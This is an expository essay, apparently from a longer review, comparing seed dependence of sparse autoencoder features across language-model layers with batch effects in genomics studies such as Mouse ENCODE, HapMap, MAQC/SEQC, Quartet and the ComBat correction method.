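| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
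| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

On GPT-2, agreement improves with depth. (The layer 7 figures differ slightly from those of the main experiment with 96 seeds.) Pythia fits Paulo and Belrose's description better, with more instability in the early layers and little change after them. On Gemma, the unstable share falls with depth, while the stable share falls and then rises.

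Seed dependence limits how well two layers can match. If a third of the features at a layer don't reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE on that layer, a comparison with the next layer will probably miss many of them too, even if the model's own representation hasn't changed. Poor matching between early layers of GPT-2 could therefore be partly noise. This explanation works less well for Gemma. Its dictionaries are about as reproducible at layer 7 as at layer 18, but layer 7 is in the range where Balagansky and colleagues found few matching descriptions. Either Gemma's representation changes quickly there, or, as they also suggest, early features are harder to describe.

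### Is the layer a nuisance variable?

Two SAEs with different seeds can train on exactly the same activations from one layer. If only one of the dictionaries has a feature for legal citations, the difference comes from SAE training, because the model was the same in both runs. This is true even when both runs have found the same plane.

The activations themselves change between layers. If a feature for legal citations is present at layer 12 and absent at layer 5, the model may not have computed it yet at layer 5. Correcting for this difference as if it were a batch effect would remove a real result, as it would in a comparison of two tissues.

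Dictionaries from different layers can differ for reasons other than the layers themselves. Most studies train one SAE per layer, so the effect of the layer can't be separated from the effect of the training run, or often from that of the sparsity level. With independent seeds, this makes layers look more different than they are. A shared seed can make them look more alike, much as two tissues can seem similar because a laboratory processed them together. Using one seed for every layer keeps the starting weights constant, but it doesn't show what would have happened with other starting weights.

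A shared start can still be useful for keeping dictionaries aligned. McDougall and colleagues, for example, start their SAEs for chat models from the finished SAEs for the base models, partly so that researchers can compare the two directly. But because of the shared start, the number of features the two dictionaries share isn't evidence of how similar the models are.

The layer is the variable of interest in studies of how a concept develops through the network, but it is closer to a nuisance variable for the claim that a model "has a feature for deception". Two teams could reach opposite conclusions about that claim just by choosing different layers. They would need to compare several layers, with several seeds at each, before treating the disagreement as a fact about the model.

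## Mouse ENCODE and HapMap: when the batch coincides with the comparison

Outsiders learned about the shared seed in Gemma Scope only because DeepMind disclosed it. Two well-known disputes in genomics also depended on processing details that the original papers omitted or misreported. In both, the batches coincided almost exactly with the groups being compared, and critics discovered this from information the instruments had stored in the data files.

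### Mouse and human tissues

In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, reported that gene expression clusters more by species than by tissue. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* explains that, by this result, a mouse heart resembles a mouse brain or liver more than it resembles a human heart. Most earlier comparisons had found the opposite, and biologists use mice to study human disease partly because they expect matching organs to regulate their genes in similar ways.

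A 2005 study had reached the same conclusion as the consortium. Irizarry recalls that it used different microarrays for the two species, and that two follow-up papers traced the apparent difference between species to the arrays.

In the public data the consortium first examined, different laboratories had handled the human and mouse samples. Lin and colleagues, who led this part of the work, therefore sequenced new samples from 13 tissues of each species in one laboratory with one protocol. The new data also clustered by species.

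Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed how those 26 samples had passed through the sequencing machines. A sequencer labels every read with an identifier, and the one for mouse pancreas begins with "D4LHBFN1:276:C2HKJACXX:4". The four parts are the machine, the run number, the flowcell (the glass slide that holds the DNA during sequencing) and the lane on that slide. The identifiers revealed five batches:

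| Batches | Machines | Human samples | Mouse samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One machine, same run, two lanes | 11 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Two other machines | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | A fourth machine | 2 (brain, pancreas) | 2 (brain, spleen) |

The layout balanced tissues quite well, because each human batch contained nearly the same tissues as one of the mouse batches, but it separated the species almost completely. In the formula for ν from the first section, batches 1 to 4 contribute nothing to the comparison of species and batch 5 contributes 1. Spreading both species evenly over all the batches would have given 6.5.

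### The corrected clusters

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man first reproduced the clustering by species. They then dropped the least expressed genes, normalized the counts, and applied ComBat, a widely used program that estimates the shift in each batch and removes it. After these steps, the samples grouped mainly by tissue. The first principal component to separate the species was the sixth, which explained 6% of the variation. The first five together explained 56%.

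They also varied the measure of expression, the distance between samples and the clustering method, but these choices mattered much less than the batch correction. Clustering is sensitive to batch effects because, as Irizarry points out, the distance between two samples adds up squared differences over all the genes. A shift of 1 in each of 10,000 genes puts two samples 100 units apart, while a tissue difference of 5 in each of 300 genes puts them 87 apart.

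Gilad and Mizrahi-Man acknowledge that removing the batch effect also removed most of any species effect. They do not claim that the corrected clusters show tissue matters more than species, and they call the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong".

### Why no correction can separate them

If all the mouse samples go through one run and all the human samples through another, the study has layout A from the first section. For each gene, the data give only the sum of the true species difference s and the run difference b, for example

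$$s + b = 10$$

Lin and colleagues in effect assumed that b = 0, which makes the species difference 10. Removing the whole gap between the runs means assuming that s = 0. The data are the same whichever assumption is true, so a correction calculated from them gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

What would help is a second equation. If the laboratory repeats the experiment with the species swapped between the runs, the run difference enters with the opposite sign:

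$$s - b = 4$$

Only s = 7 and b = 3 satisfy both equations. Putting both species in one run also isolates s, because b then cancels and the observed difference is s plus noise.

Batch 5 contained a human brain and a mouse brain, which gave the ENCODE data a weak second equation of this kind. But one pair of samples can't provide reliable estimates for ten thousand genes, and Gilad considered it too little to work with.

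The data do not settle whether these samples group by species or by tissue, so incidental choices in the analysis can determine the result. Tran, Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), in *A graph-based algorithm for RNA-seq data normalization*, applied ComBat to the same 26 samples in two ways. Correcting the raw counts produced clusters mostly by species, while correcting normalized counts produced clusters mostly by tissue. Tran and colleagues take this as evidence that normalizing first improves batch correction. There are good general reasons to normalize, but these samples can't show that it helped, because treating tissue clusters as the better result assumes an answer to the disputed question.

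### The referees and the consortium's reply

In the referee reports that the journal published with Gilad and Mizrahi-Man's article, three referees approved it and the fourth, Irizarry, approved it with reservations. He did not see why Gilad and Mizrahi-Man had used ComBat, since removing species differences would be expected to stop samples from clustering by species. Michael Eisen, one of the three who approved the article, saw the corrected analysis more as an illustration of the design flaw than as a result.

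Irizarry also suggested that Gilad and Mizrahi-Man gauge the size of the batch effect by comparing the two mouse machines with each other, and the two human lanes with each other. A large difference would show that sequencing alone can shift the data a great deal. A small one would be less informative, because the machine used for the human samples might still differ from both mouse machines. Gilad replied that it was up to the consortium to rule out a technical explanation.

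Lin and colleagues rejected the criticism in comments on the article. They argued that correcting for these batches amounted to normalizing each species separately, which they already knew would make the samples cluster by tissue. This is essentially Irizarry's objection. It is a good reason to disregard the corrected clusters, but it doesn't make the original ones more trustworthy.

Their second and more effective response was to sequence 24 of the 26 samples again with the species mixed across lanes. The samples still clustered by species. Irizarry updated his post to say that the new data suggested that lane and instrument were not the cause.

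However, the new experiment sequenced the same tissue samples again, so it couldn't remove confounding differences that arose before sequencing. The human tissue came from deceased donors of various ages, while the mice were ten-week-old littermates. An outside laboratory inferred each donor's sex from the sequence data and found that the human and mouse donors were of opposite sexes for seven of the 13 tissues.

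Gilad also disputed that the new data looked the same as the old. He found that the correlation between the positions of matching human and mouse tissues on the first principal component was 0.40 in the original data and 0.64 in the new data. He concluded that the original runs had exaggerated the difference between species. With only about a dozen tissues, a change of that size is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues accepted that the datasets differed but thought their conclusion still held.

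The reanalysis therefore shows that the 2014 sequencing data could not support the consortium's claim, but evidence that human and mouse samples cluster by tissue has to come from other studies. The repeat experiment makes it unlikely that the sequencing runs explain all of the clustering by species, but it doesn't show how much is due to how the tissue was collected. Confounding from tissue collection may be hard to avoid in any study, because researchers can't collect organs from people as they do from laboratory mice.

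### European and Asian cell lines

A similar dispute had taken place eight years earlier. Spielman, Cheung and colleagues compared gene expression in cell lines from people of European ancestry with expression in lines from Chinese and Japanese people. The lines came from HapMap, an international catalogue of human genetic variation. About a quarter of the 4,197 genes they tested differed between the groups at a strict threshold (p below 0.00001).

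Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalyzed the HapMap data with a method that uses all the p-values, not only the smallest. Genes that don't differ between groups have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of theirs should be above 0.5. If 11% of all p-values are above 0.5, then about 22% of the genes don't differ. Akey and colleagues estimated that at least 78% of the genes differed, which they found implausible. Their own study of European and Yoruba cell lines had given about 17%. To match that study's sample size, they repeatedly drew eight people from each HapMap group, but the average estimate was still 43%.

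They then looked at the header of each array file, which contains the date of its creation. Spielman and colleagues had processed most of the European samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues ran three more tests with the year:

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Samples from different years | 94% |
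| European and Asian samples, adjusted for year | 0% |
| European samples from different years | 79% |

Adjusting for the year also removes nearly everything that distinguishes the populations, so the 0% doesn't mean that they are alike. Akey and colleagues say that some of the reported differences may not be batch effects. The last row is better evidence of a batch effect because it compares only Europeans, so differences in ancestry between Europeans and Asians can't affect it. In that comparison, the year alone was associated with differences about as widespread as those between the populations.

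Price and Robinson later wrote that the confounding with year probably caused more than 4,000 reported differences. That figure appears to be the number of genes tested, of which about 1,100 were found to differ.

In their reply, Spielman and Cheung accepted the dates. They conceded that their paper was wrong to say they had randomized the processing of the cell lines by population. They explained that the mistake arose because other European lines, which were not part of the HapMap sample, had grown in the same batch as the Asian ones.

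They also mentioned that four of the European samples were processed outside 2003–2004. If the laboratory processed those four alongside the Asian samples, they allow a little comparison within a year. However many Asian samples there were, four European samples can't bring ν above 4, the value for a balanced study with eight people in each group.

Spielman and Cheung still defended their findings, citing a study by another group that they said confirmed them and arguing that Akey and colleagues had examined only one part of the paper. For the genes with the strongest evidence of control by a nearby genetic variant, differences between populations in the variant's frequency largely explained the differences in expression. This is a better argument than the comparison of averages, because researchers can check a variant's effect among people of the same ancestry. But as Akey and colleagues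 also point out, if researchers pool the populations, any variant that is more common in one of them will also be more common in some processing years, so its effect is again confounded with the batch effect.

A later comparison suggests that some real differences exist. *Transcriptomic population markers for human population discrimination* (2018) reports 189 genes with different expression in European and Chinese cell lines, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The relation between its p-values and false discovery rates suggests that the study tested about 3,700 probes. Roughly 5% of them therefore differed, compared with the quarter that Spielman and colleagues reported. This comparison is rough because the studies used different arrays and thresholds.

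### How to find a hidden batch

Both groups of critics began with metadata that the original authors had not analyzed: the dates in the array files in one case, and the identifiers of the sequencing reads in the other. Tabulating these against the study groups takes little work and can expose confounding before anyone analyzes gene expression.

Analysts can also look for batches in the measurements themselves by computing the main principal components, then either plotting the samples colored by batch or testing whether each component is associated with the date, machine or position. Price and Robinson tested six components from 30 samples against seven variables. Two components were associated with a sample's row on the chip (both p = 0.005) and one with the chip itself (p = 0.023). Since 42 tests should give about two results below 0.05 by chance, the evidence is considerably stronger for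 a row effect than for a chip effect.

Price and Robinson also plotted all the p-values from their comparison of study groups. Real differences produce a surplus of low values, while a surplus of high values suggests that the statistical model is missing an important variable, often the batch.

Plots and tests of principal components are least useful when batch and biological group are completely confounded. If every mouse sample is in one run and every human sample in another, a plot colored by species looks the same as one colored by run. Comparing batches within one group avoids this problem, provided the group spans more than one batch. Akey and colleagues did this with the European samples, and Irizarry proposed it for the mice.

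Metadata can also be incomplete or wrong. The read identifiers in the ENCODE study showed the sequencing runs but not how long the human tissue had waited before freezing. The consortium's public records initially listed donors of opposite sex for 11 of the 13 tissues, an error it corrected after critics pointed it out. Instead of relying on those records, the outside laboratory counted reads from XIST, a gene that is active in females, and from genes on the Y chromosome.

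## MAQC, SEQC and Quartet: measuring the same samples in many laboratories

The critics of the ENCODE and HapMap studies had to reconstruct the batches afterwards, and even then couldn't tell how much of each difference was technical. Sending the same RNA to several laboratories makes this easier to find out, because any systematic difference between their readings must then come from the measurement. Several large projects have done this and found that laboratories agree much better on how two samples differ than on how much RNA either one contains.

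### Four samples, three sites

The US Food and Drug Administration led the first of these, the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), which published its main results in 2006. The agency expected companies to submit microarray data with their products. But as *Cross-platform comparability of microarray technology* explains, nobody had tested the accuracy of microarrays extensively, because there were no calibrated RNA samples. MAQC chose two commercial stocks of human RNA: sample A, from ten tumor cell lines, and sample B, from brain tissue. Samples C and D are mixtures of A and B in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3.

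The project tested seven microarray platforms, in most cases at three sites each, with five replicates of every sample per site. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, reanalyzed 293 arrays from five of the platforms, using the 12,091 genes that the platforms had in common. These are the ranges of the median correlations they found:

| Comparison | Median correlation |
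|---|---|
| Same sample, same platform, different sites | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Same sample, different platforms | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Ratio between two samples, different platforms | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Ratios between two samples are therefore more consistent across platforms than the readings themselves. Sites using the same platform also differed more in their readings than in the pattern across the four samples. Between 71% and nearly 100% of genes had a different average reading at different sites, but the pattern changed from site to site for only 1% to 18%. Between platforms, the pattern changed for 30% of genes. Some of these differences are probably too small to matter, because technical replicates have so little noise that a statistical test can detect tiny effects.

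Chen and colleagues also criticized how MAQC had measured agreement. Correlation ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, so two laboratories' readings can correlate perfectly even if one laboratory's are all twice as high as the other's. The ratios between samples A and B also run from about a thousandth to a thousand, and such a wide range makes high correlations easy to get.

MAQC also measured the overlap between lists of genes that differed between samples. When Chen and colleagues ranked genes by p-value, the top 100 from two platforms had only 14 in common. Yet the other 86 genes all differed at least 8.5-fold between the samples, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹. The overlap was low because thousands of genes differ and each platform ranked different ones at the top. Low overlap between SAE dictionaries may have the same explanation. In the synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues,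 dictionaries matched the true features much better than they matched each other.

### What a known mixture can test

Replicates show precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. Testing accuracy, or how close measurements come to the truth, requires knowing something about the true values. An earlier study of ten laboratories, described in the National Academies' *Validation of Toxicogenomic Technologies* (2007), used replicates of two RNA samples to assess precision. To assess accuracy, the researchers designed the samples so that they knew in advance how four genes would differ between them.

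Mixtures extend this kind of test to every gene that differs between A and B, even though nobody knows how much RNA either sample contains. Suppose that a gene's true amount is 40 in sample A and 8 in sample B. The mixtures must then contain

$$C = 0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 8 = 32, \qquad D = 0.25 \times 40 + 0.75 \times 8 = 16$$

Imagine three laboratories that each get exactly the same readings every time they repeat the measurement:

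| Sample | True amount | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 32 | 32 | 30 | 74 |
| D | 16 | 16 | 16 | 42 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| C, predicted from the laboratory's own A and B | | 32 | 24.5 | 74 |

All three laboratories would score perfectly on replicates alone. The mixture, sample C, shows the problem with laboratory 2, whose instrument can't read above 30. Based on its readings of A and B, the laboratory should measure 24.5 for sample C, but it measures 30.

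Laboratory 3 passes the test although all its readings are wrong. Its instrument doubles the true amount and adds 10, but the prediction still holds because the mixtures are affected in the same way as A and B. The added 10 also changes the measured ratio of A to B from 5 to about 3.5. The mixture test therefore checks whether readings rise in a straight line with the amount of RNA, which is an important part of accuracy, but it does not establish the amount itself.

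In the MAQC data, between 88% and more than 99% of genes came within a factor of 1.41 of the prediction, depending on the platform. Affymetrix arrays did best, but Chen and colleagues suspect this is partly because their readings covered a narrower range. Compressing all differences leaves less room for readings to deviate from the prediction.

### The same samples on sequencing machines

The Sequencing Quality Control project (SEQC) repeated the exercise with RNA sequencing. *A comprehensive assessment of RNA-seq accuracy, reproducibility and information content* (SEQC/MAQC-III Consortium, 2014) reports results from six sites using Illumina's HiSeq 2000 and four using Life Technologies' SOLiD, plus a few runs on a third platform. Each site prepared four libraries (sets of DNA fragments ready for sequencing) from every sample. The main sites also sequenced a fifth, manufacturer-prepared library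 of each sample. Before mixing A and B, the consortium added known amounts of 92 synthetic RNAs, called spike-ins.

The spike-ins showed that measurements of absolute amounts were unreliable. Their share of all reads varied from 1% to 2.5% on the HiSeq and from 2.5% to 4.7% on the SOLiD, and it varied even between libraries that one site made from the same sample. The manufacturer's libraries gave nearly the same share at every site, so the variation probably came from preparing the libraries rather than sequencing them. Measurements of some individual spike-ins were also consistently too high or too low, by up to a factor of ten, and more replicates would not have corrected this.

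The two sequencing platforms also differed on real genes. For 5,056 of them, or 9%, only one platform detected expression. The consortium couldn't settle these cases with PCR, the usual reference method, because different PCR assays also gave conflicting results, and it concluded that there is no gold standard.

Ratios between samples were much more consistent. For 843 genes, the ratio of A to B correlated at 0.98 between the two sequencing platforms, and at 0.93 or 0.94 between each of them and TaqMan, a PCR-based method. For 59% of all 55,674 genes, measured expression in C and D fell between A and B in the correct order. The remaining 41% are not all errors, because a gene expressed equally in A and B has no correct order.

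The consortium also ran a null test by comparing sample A at one site with sample A at another. No gene truly differs between the two, but standard analyses produced thousands of false positives. The consortium then required at least a twofold change and dropped weakly expressed genes. With these filters, the number of false positives fell below 1.5% of the number of genes found when comparing A with B, apart from a few outliers. Different sites then agreed on up to 95% of the genes that differed between A and B. These figures are somewhat better than other studies should expect. The consortium tuned the filters on the same data, and tumor cell lines differ so much from brain tissue that discarding every change below twofold loses little. In a study of a mild disease, the same cutoff might discard most of the real effects.

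Some findings that did not replicate turned out to be real. Cells build RNA by joining segments copied from a gene, and a sequencing read that spans a junction shows which segments they joined. Five versions of the analysis software together reported 2.6 million junctions that were missing from existing catalogues, but only 32% of these appeared in the results of all five. The consortium tested a selection by PCR. It confirmed all 133 tested junctions that three programs had found on both platforms, and 18 of the 22 that only one program had found. Those 22 are not typical of unreplicated findings, because each had hundreds of supporting reads. Similarly, the feature for Supreme Court citations was genuine even though only one of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries contained it.

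### Spreading samples over batches

Chen and colleagues attribute the good agreement on ratios to blocking. Every site measured all four samples, so samples were compared within a site, and anything peculiar to that site affected both samples in the comparison. SEQC also used blocking within the sequencing machine: each site labelled its libraries with DNA barcodes and pooled them, so every lane sequenced the same material. If the mouse ENCODE consortium had pooled its human and mouse samples this way, differences between lanes could not have been confounded with differences between species.

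Randomization assigns samples to batches by chance, which prevents deliberate or habitual grouping but does not guarantee balance. If the twelve samples from the first section, six from each group, are randomly divided into two batches of six, each batch gets three from each group only 43% of the time. About 8% of the time, one batch gets five or six from the same group, and ν (the measure of how much the samples contribute to the comparison) falls from 3 to 1.67 or less. Blocking guarantees an even split, and randomizing within each batch then protects against nuisances that nobody thought to block, such as a sample's position on a chip. Combining the two is called stratified randomization.

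The methylation study of lean and obese men compared two layouts directly. The differences it found with the two groups on separate chips all disappeared under stratified randomization. Price and Robinson's own study shows why randomization alone may not be enough. They randomized all the samples on their chips, including the 30 they wanted to compare, ten from each of three genotypes. With so few samples per genotype, the genotypes were unevenly distributed over chips and rows, and so partly confounded with them.

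Blocking also requires having all the samples at the start. In their review of batch effects, Yu and colleagues call randomization ideal but almost impossible in practice, because studies that follow patients for years or recruit at several hospitals must process samples as they arrive. A laboratory can still include the same reference sample in every batch.

### A family of reference samples

MAQC's samples are a fairly easy test. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* points out that A and B differ in more than 15,000 genes, so a laboratory that can tell them apart may still miss the smaller differences between patients. The Quartet Project (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials*) used samples that are much more alike. It grew cell lines from the blood cells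 of a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters, and prepared more than 1,000 vials of each reference material: DNA, RNA, protein and metabolites (small molecules such as sugars).

The family relationships provide a test of each analysis, which should distinguish the four people but also find three genetic groups, since the twins share their DNA. The project scores each laboratory by its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the distance between different people's samples with the distance between replicates of one person's sample. *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study* combined this approach with MAQC's by also mixing RNA from the mother and one twin in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3.

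Laboratories varied widely even within single batches, with signal-to-noise ratios from 8.7 to 31.0 for RNA sequencing and from 0.9 to 30.5 for protein measurements. The average ratios for two brands of sequencing machine were almost equal, at 20.4 and 19.5, so the laboratory seems to matter more than the machine. According to *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies*, the ten-laboratory study had reached a similar conclusion about microarrays.

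### Dividing by the reference

In the ratio method, a laboratory runs a reference sample in every batch and divides each gene's reading in the study samples by its reading in the reference. Suppose that batch b multiplies the true amount of a gene's RNA by some factor k. For study sample s and reference r,

$$\frac{I_s}{I_r} = \frac{k_b\,C_s}{k_b\,C_r} = \frac{C_s}{C_r}$$

The factor cancels whatever its size, so nobody needs to know it. It can also differ between genes, because each gene's value is divided separately. On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction, and the reference supplies the second equation that the ENCODE data lacked. If species and run together account for a difference of 10, and the reference sample measures 3 higher in the run with the higher values, the species difference is 7.

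The cancellation fails if the batch also adds background to the reading. Laboratory 3 in the table above would report a ratio of 3.5 between A and B, while a laboratory with no added background would report 5. Chen and colleagues had already made this point about ratios in general. The reference reading also contains random error, and dividing by it passes the same error on to every sample in the batch. If a single reading has variance σ² on the logarithmic scale, the average of m reference replicates has variance σ²/m. The method therefore replaces the old batch effect with a small new one, which shrinks as the laboratory adds reference replicates.

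In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this method with six others, including ComBat, on Quartet data. They used one twin as the reference and treated the other twin, the father and the mother as three groups to tell apart. For each type of molecule, they selected 45 study samples from 15 batches in two ways. In the balanced layout, every batch contributed one sample from each of these three people. In the confounded layout, every batch contributed three samples from only one of them.

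In the balanced layout, uncorrected data predicted sex and age about as well as corrected data did. It also did about as well as data corrected by most methods at estimating the differences between people. ComBat and centering (subtracting each batch's mean) grouped the samples by person perfectly in this layout, but in the confounded layout they did hardly better than chance. Centering would be expected to fail there, because subtracting the mean of a batch that contains only one person removes everything distinctive about that person. The ratio method worked in both layouts and had the best overall score.

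The test favored the ratio method more than most real studies would. The reference and the study samples came from one family and one type of cell, so nearly all the same genes were active in both. The known differences used as the standard also came from comparisons within batches, which the ratio method preserves.

The confounded layout was also milder than that of the ENCODE study, because each person's samples still came from five batches. This may explain why surrogate variable analysis, a correction method that needs no reference samples, did well too. Batch shifts partly average out over five batches, and analysts can estimate the size of the shifts by comparing the same person's samples across batches. Neither would be possible with one batch per group. Surrogate variable analysis is also designed to preserve differences between groups that the analyst names in advance, which may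 help it in a test that rewards separating those groups.

Yu and colleagues mention an earlier simulation study in which the ratio method, like every other method tested, performed worse under strong confounding. They suggest that the simulation relied on unrealistic assumptions about batch effects.

### Reference samples and patients' samples

The ratio method can't correct a gene that is inactive in the reference, so a female reference can't be used to correct genes on the Y chromosome. The method also can't be applied to old data that lack a reference, and it assumes that the reference stays the same from batch to batch. Yu and colleagues recommend only two or three reference replicates for every 96 libraries, and the reference doesn't have to be perfect. When they added random noise of three standard deviations to it, the signal-to-noise ratio in the confounded RNA data was still 10.3,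 compared with below zero for uncorrected data.

Zheng and colleagues go further and call absolute measurement the root cause of irreproducibility in this kind of data, but their own results suggest it is only one cause. Dividing every sample in a batch by the same reference removes differences between batches, but on a logarithmic scale it leaves the distances between samples within a batch unchanged. The division therefore can't help a laboratory whose replicates of one person's sample are nearly as far apart as samples from different people.

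A more basic objection is that reference samples are cleaner than clinical ones and skip the first laboratory steps. *Quartet metabolite reference materials for inter-laboratory proficiency test and data integration* acknowledges that its samples can't test how well a laboratory extracts metabolites from cells, because they arrive as dried extracts. The RNA references arrive as purified RNA, so they can't test RNA extraction either. In the clinical trial that misclassified 162 patients, a new solution for extracting RNA caused the errors. A tube of purified reference RNA in every batch would have given the same measurements before and after the change, so dividing the patients' measurements by the reference's would not have corrected their shifted scores.

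## ComBat and the glatiramer acetate comparison

Most studies don't include a reference sample in every batch, so analysts must estimate batch effects from the study samples. The best-known program for this is ComBat, which Gilad and Mizrahi-Man applied to the mouse and human tissues. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic designed it for small batches (*Adjusting batch effects in microarray expression data using empirical Bayes methods*, 2007), because earlier methods needed more than 25 samples per batch and most microarray studies had far fewer. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six correction programs, and ComBat did best on most measures. Brain-imaging researchers also use it to combine scans from different hospitals. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (Jodoin, Edde and colleagues, 2025) reports that ComBat has more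 than 8,000 citations.

### A shift and a scale for every gene

ComBat estimates a separate shift for each gene in each batch, along with a factor for how widely the readings scatter. For gene g in sample j of batch i, its model is

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\epsilon_{ijg}$$

The subscript j now stands for a sample, not a study group. The gene's overall level is α. X describes the sample's properties, such as whether the patient is ill, and β is their effect on the gene. The additive batch effect γ raises or lowers all the batch's readings for that gene. The multiplicative batch effect δ scales the noise ε, which has variance σ² for that gene.

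The calculation has three steps, which Tomo and Nakaki (2025) set out in *iComBat*. First, an ordinary regression for each gene estimates α, β and σ, with a term for every batch so that batch shifts don't distort β. ComBat then standardizes the readings:

$$Z_{ijg} = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma_g}\Big[\,Y_{ijg} - \big(\hat\alpha_g + X_{ij}\hat\beta_g\big)\Big]$$

This subtracts the gene's usual level and the estimated effects of illness, age and so on, and puts all genes on one scale. The batch effect and noise remain. The raw estimate of the gene's shift, γ̂, is the average of Z over the batch's samples, and the raw estimate of δ² is the variance of Z within the batch.

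In the second step, ComBat improves these raw estimates by comparing each gene with the others. It assumes that the shifts of all the genes in a batch come from one normal distribution, and that their variances come from one inverse gamma distribution (a skewed distribution over positive numbers that keeps the algebra simple):

$$\gamma_{ig} \sim N(\bar\gamma_i,\ \tau_i^2), \qquad \delta_{ig}^2 \sim \text{InverseGamma}(a_i,\ b_i)$$

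Statisticians call such distributions priors. ComBat's method is called "empirical Bayes" because it estimates the priors from the data, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics an analyst chooses them before seeing the data. The prior mean γ̄ and prior variance τ² are the mean and variance of the raw shifts across all the genes in the batch. ComBat chooses a and b so that the prior for the variances has the same mean and variance as the raw variances.

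Combining the prior with a gene's own readings from the n samples in the batch gives the final estimates:

$$\gamma_{ig}^* = \frac{n_i \tau_i^2\, \hat\gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}^{2*}\, \bar\gamma_i}{n_i \tau_i^2 + \delta_{ig}^{2*}}, \qquad \delta_{ig}^{2*} = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j (Z_{ijg} - \gamma_{ig}^*)^2}{\frac{n_i}{2} + a_i - 1}$$

Each formula uses the result of the other, so the program starts from the raw variance and alternates between them. The loop in the source code (*R/helper.R*) ends once no estimate changes by more than 0.01%.

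The third step removes the estimated batch effect and returns the reading to its original scale:

$$Y_{ijg}^* = \frac{\hat\sigma_g}{\delta_{ig}^*}\,(Z_{ijg} - \gamma_{ig}^*) + \hat\alpha_g + X_{ij}\hat\beta_g$$

### One gene in a batch of five

Suppose that a batch has five samples and that one gene's raw shift is 1.0. Across all genes, the shifts in this batch have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. The estimated shift is then

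$$\gamma^* = \frac{5 \times 0.1 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 0.4}{5 \times 0.1 + 1} = \frac{0.9}{1.5} = 0.6$$

ComBat has moved the estimate two thirds of the way from the gene's own average toward the average of all genes, because the prior gets twice the weight of the gene's own average. The average of five readings with a noise variance of 1 has a variance of 0.2, which is twice the prior variance of 0.1. In a batch of 50 samples, the estimate would be 0.9.

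Suppose the gene's usual level is 8, its σ is 2, and an untreated sample reads 12, which gives a standardized value of 2. With δ equal to 1, the adjusted reading is 2 × (2 − 0.6) + 8 = 10.8. Subtracting the raw shift would have given 10.

Pooling helps because a bad lot of reagent or a warm room usually affects thousands of genes at once. The other genes therefore provide information about which shifts are plausible in this batch, and a shift far from the rest is more likely to be partly noise. If the prior is accurate, pooling reduces the expected squared error of the estimate from 0.2 to 0.067 in the batch of five, but only from 0.020 to 0.017 in a batch of 50. However, ComBat undercorrects a gene whose shift really is unusual. If the true shift in the example were 1.0, it would on average leave 0.4 of that shift in the data.

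ComBat often shrinks the shifts in real batches less than in this example, partly because it calculates τ² from the raw shifts, which include sampling noise. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the priors that ComBat estimated for a bladder cancer dataset. One batch had five samples and a prior variance of 0.46, and ComBat would shrink a raw shift of 1.0 in that batch only to 0.82.

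The variances shrink far more. In the formula for δ², the prior has as much influence as 2(a − 1) samples. In the bladder cancer data, a was between 30 and 100, so the prior had the weight of 58 to 198 samples, while the batches had between 4 and 19. ComBat therefore replaced each gene's variance with something close to the batch's average. That is sensible for four samples but less so for large batches. Jodoin and colleagues tested ComBat on brain scans and found that a poor prior for the variance still distorted the result with more than about 100 people.

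ComBat also has a version for batches in which the raw estimates don't follow the assumed distributions. For each gene, it uses the other genes' raw estimates directly as the prior and gives more weight to those that fit that gene's readings well.

### What the model leaves out

Walker, Liao and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data*, ran an early test of the method in a study of muscular dystrophy. One laboratory processed the patients' samples and another processed the healthy controls', so the researchers put identical pooled blood RNA in every batch to link the two. They also simulated data with 600 genes that truly differed. When the simulated batch effects hid these differences, an uncorrected analysis found 265 of the 600, and a corrected one found 528 with 70 false positives. When the batch effects exaggerated the differences, the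 correction reduced the false positives from 189 to 45 but also lost 128 of the 600 real differences. In the real data, 85 genes differed between the two laboratories' identical reference samples before correction and none did afterwards. The same reference samples had helped to estimate the correction, which makes this last result less impressive.

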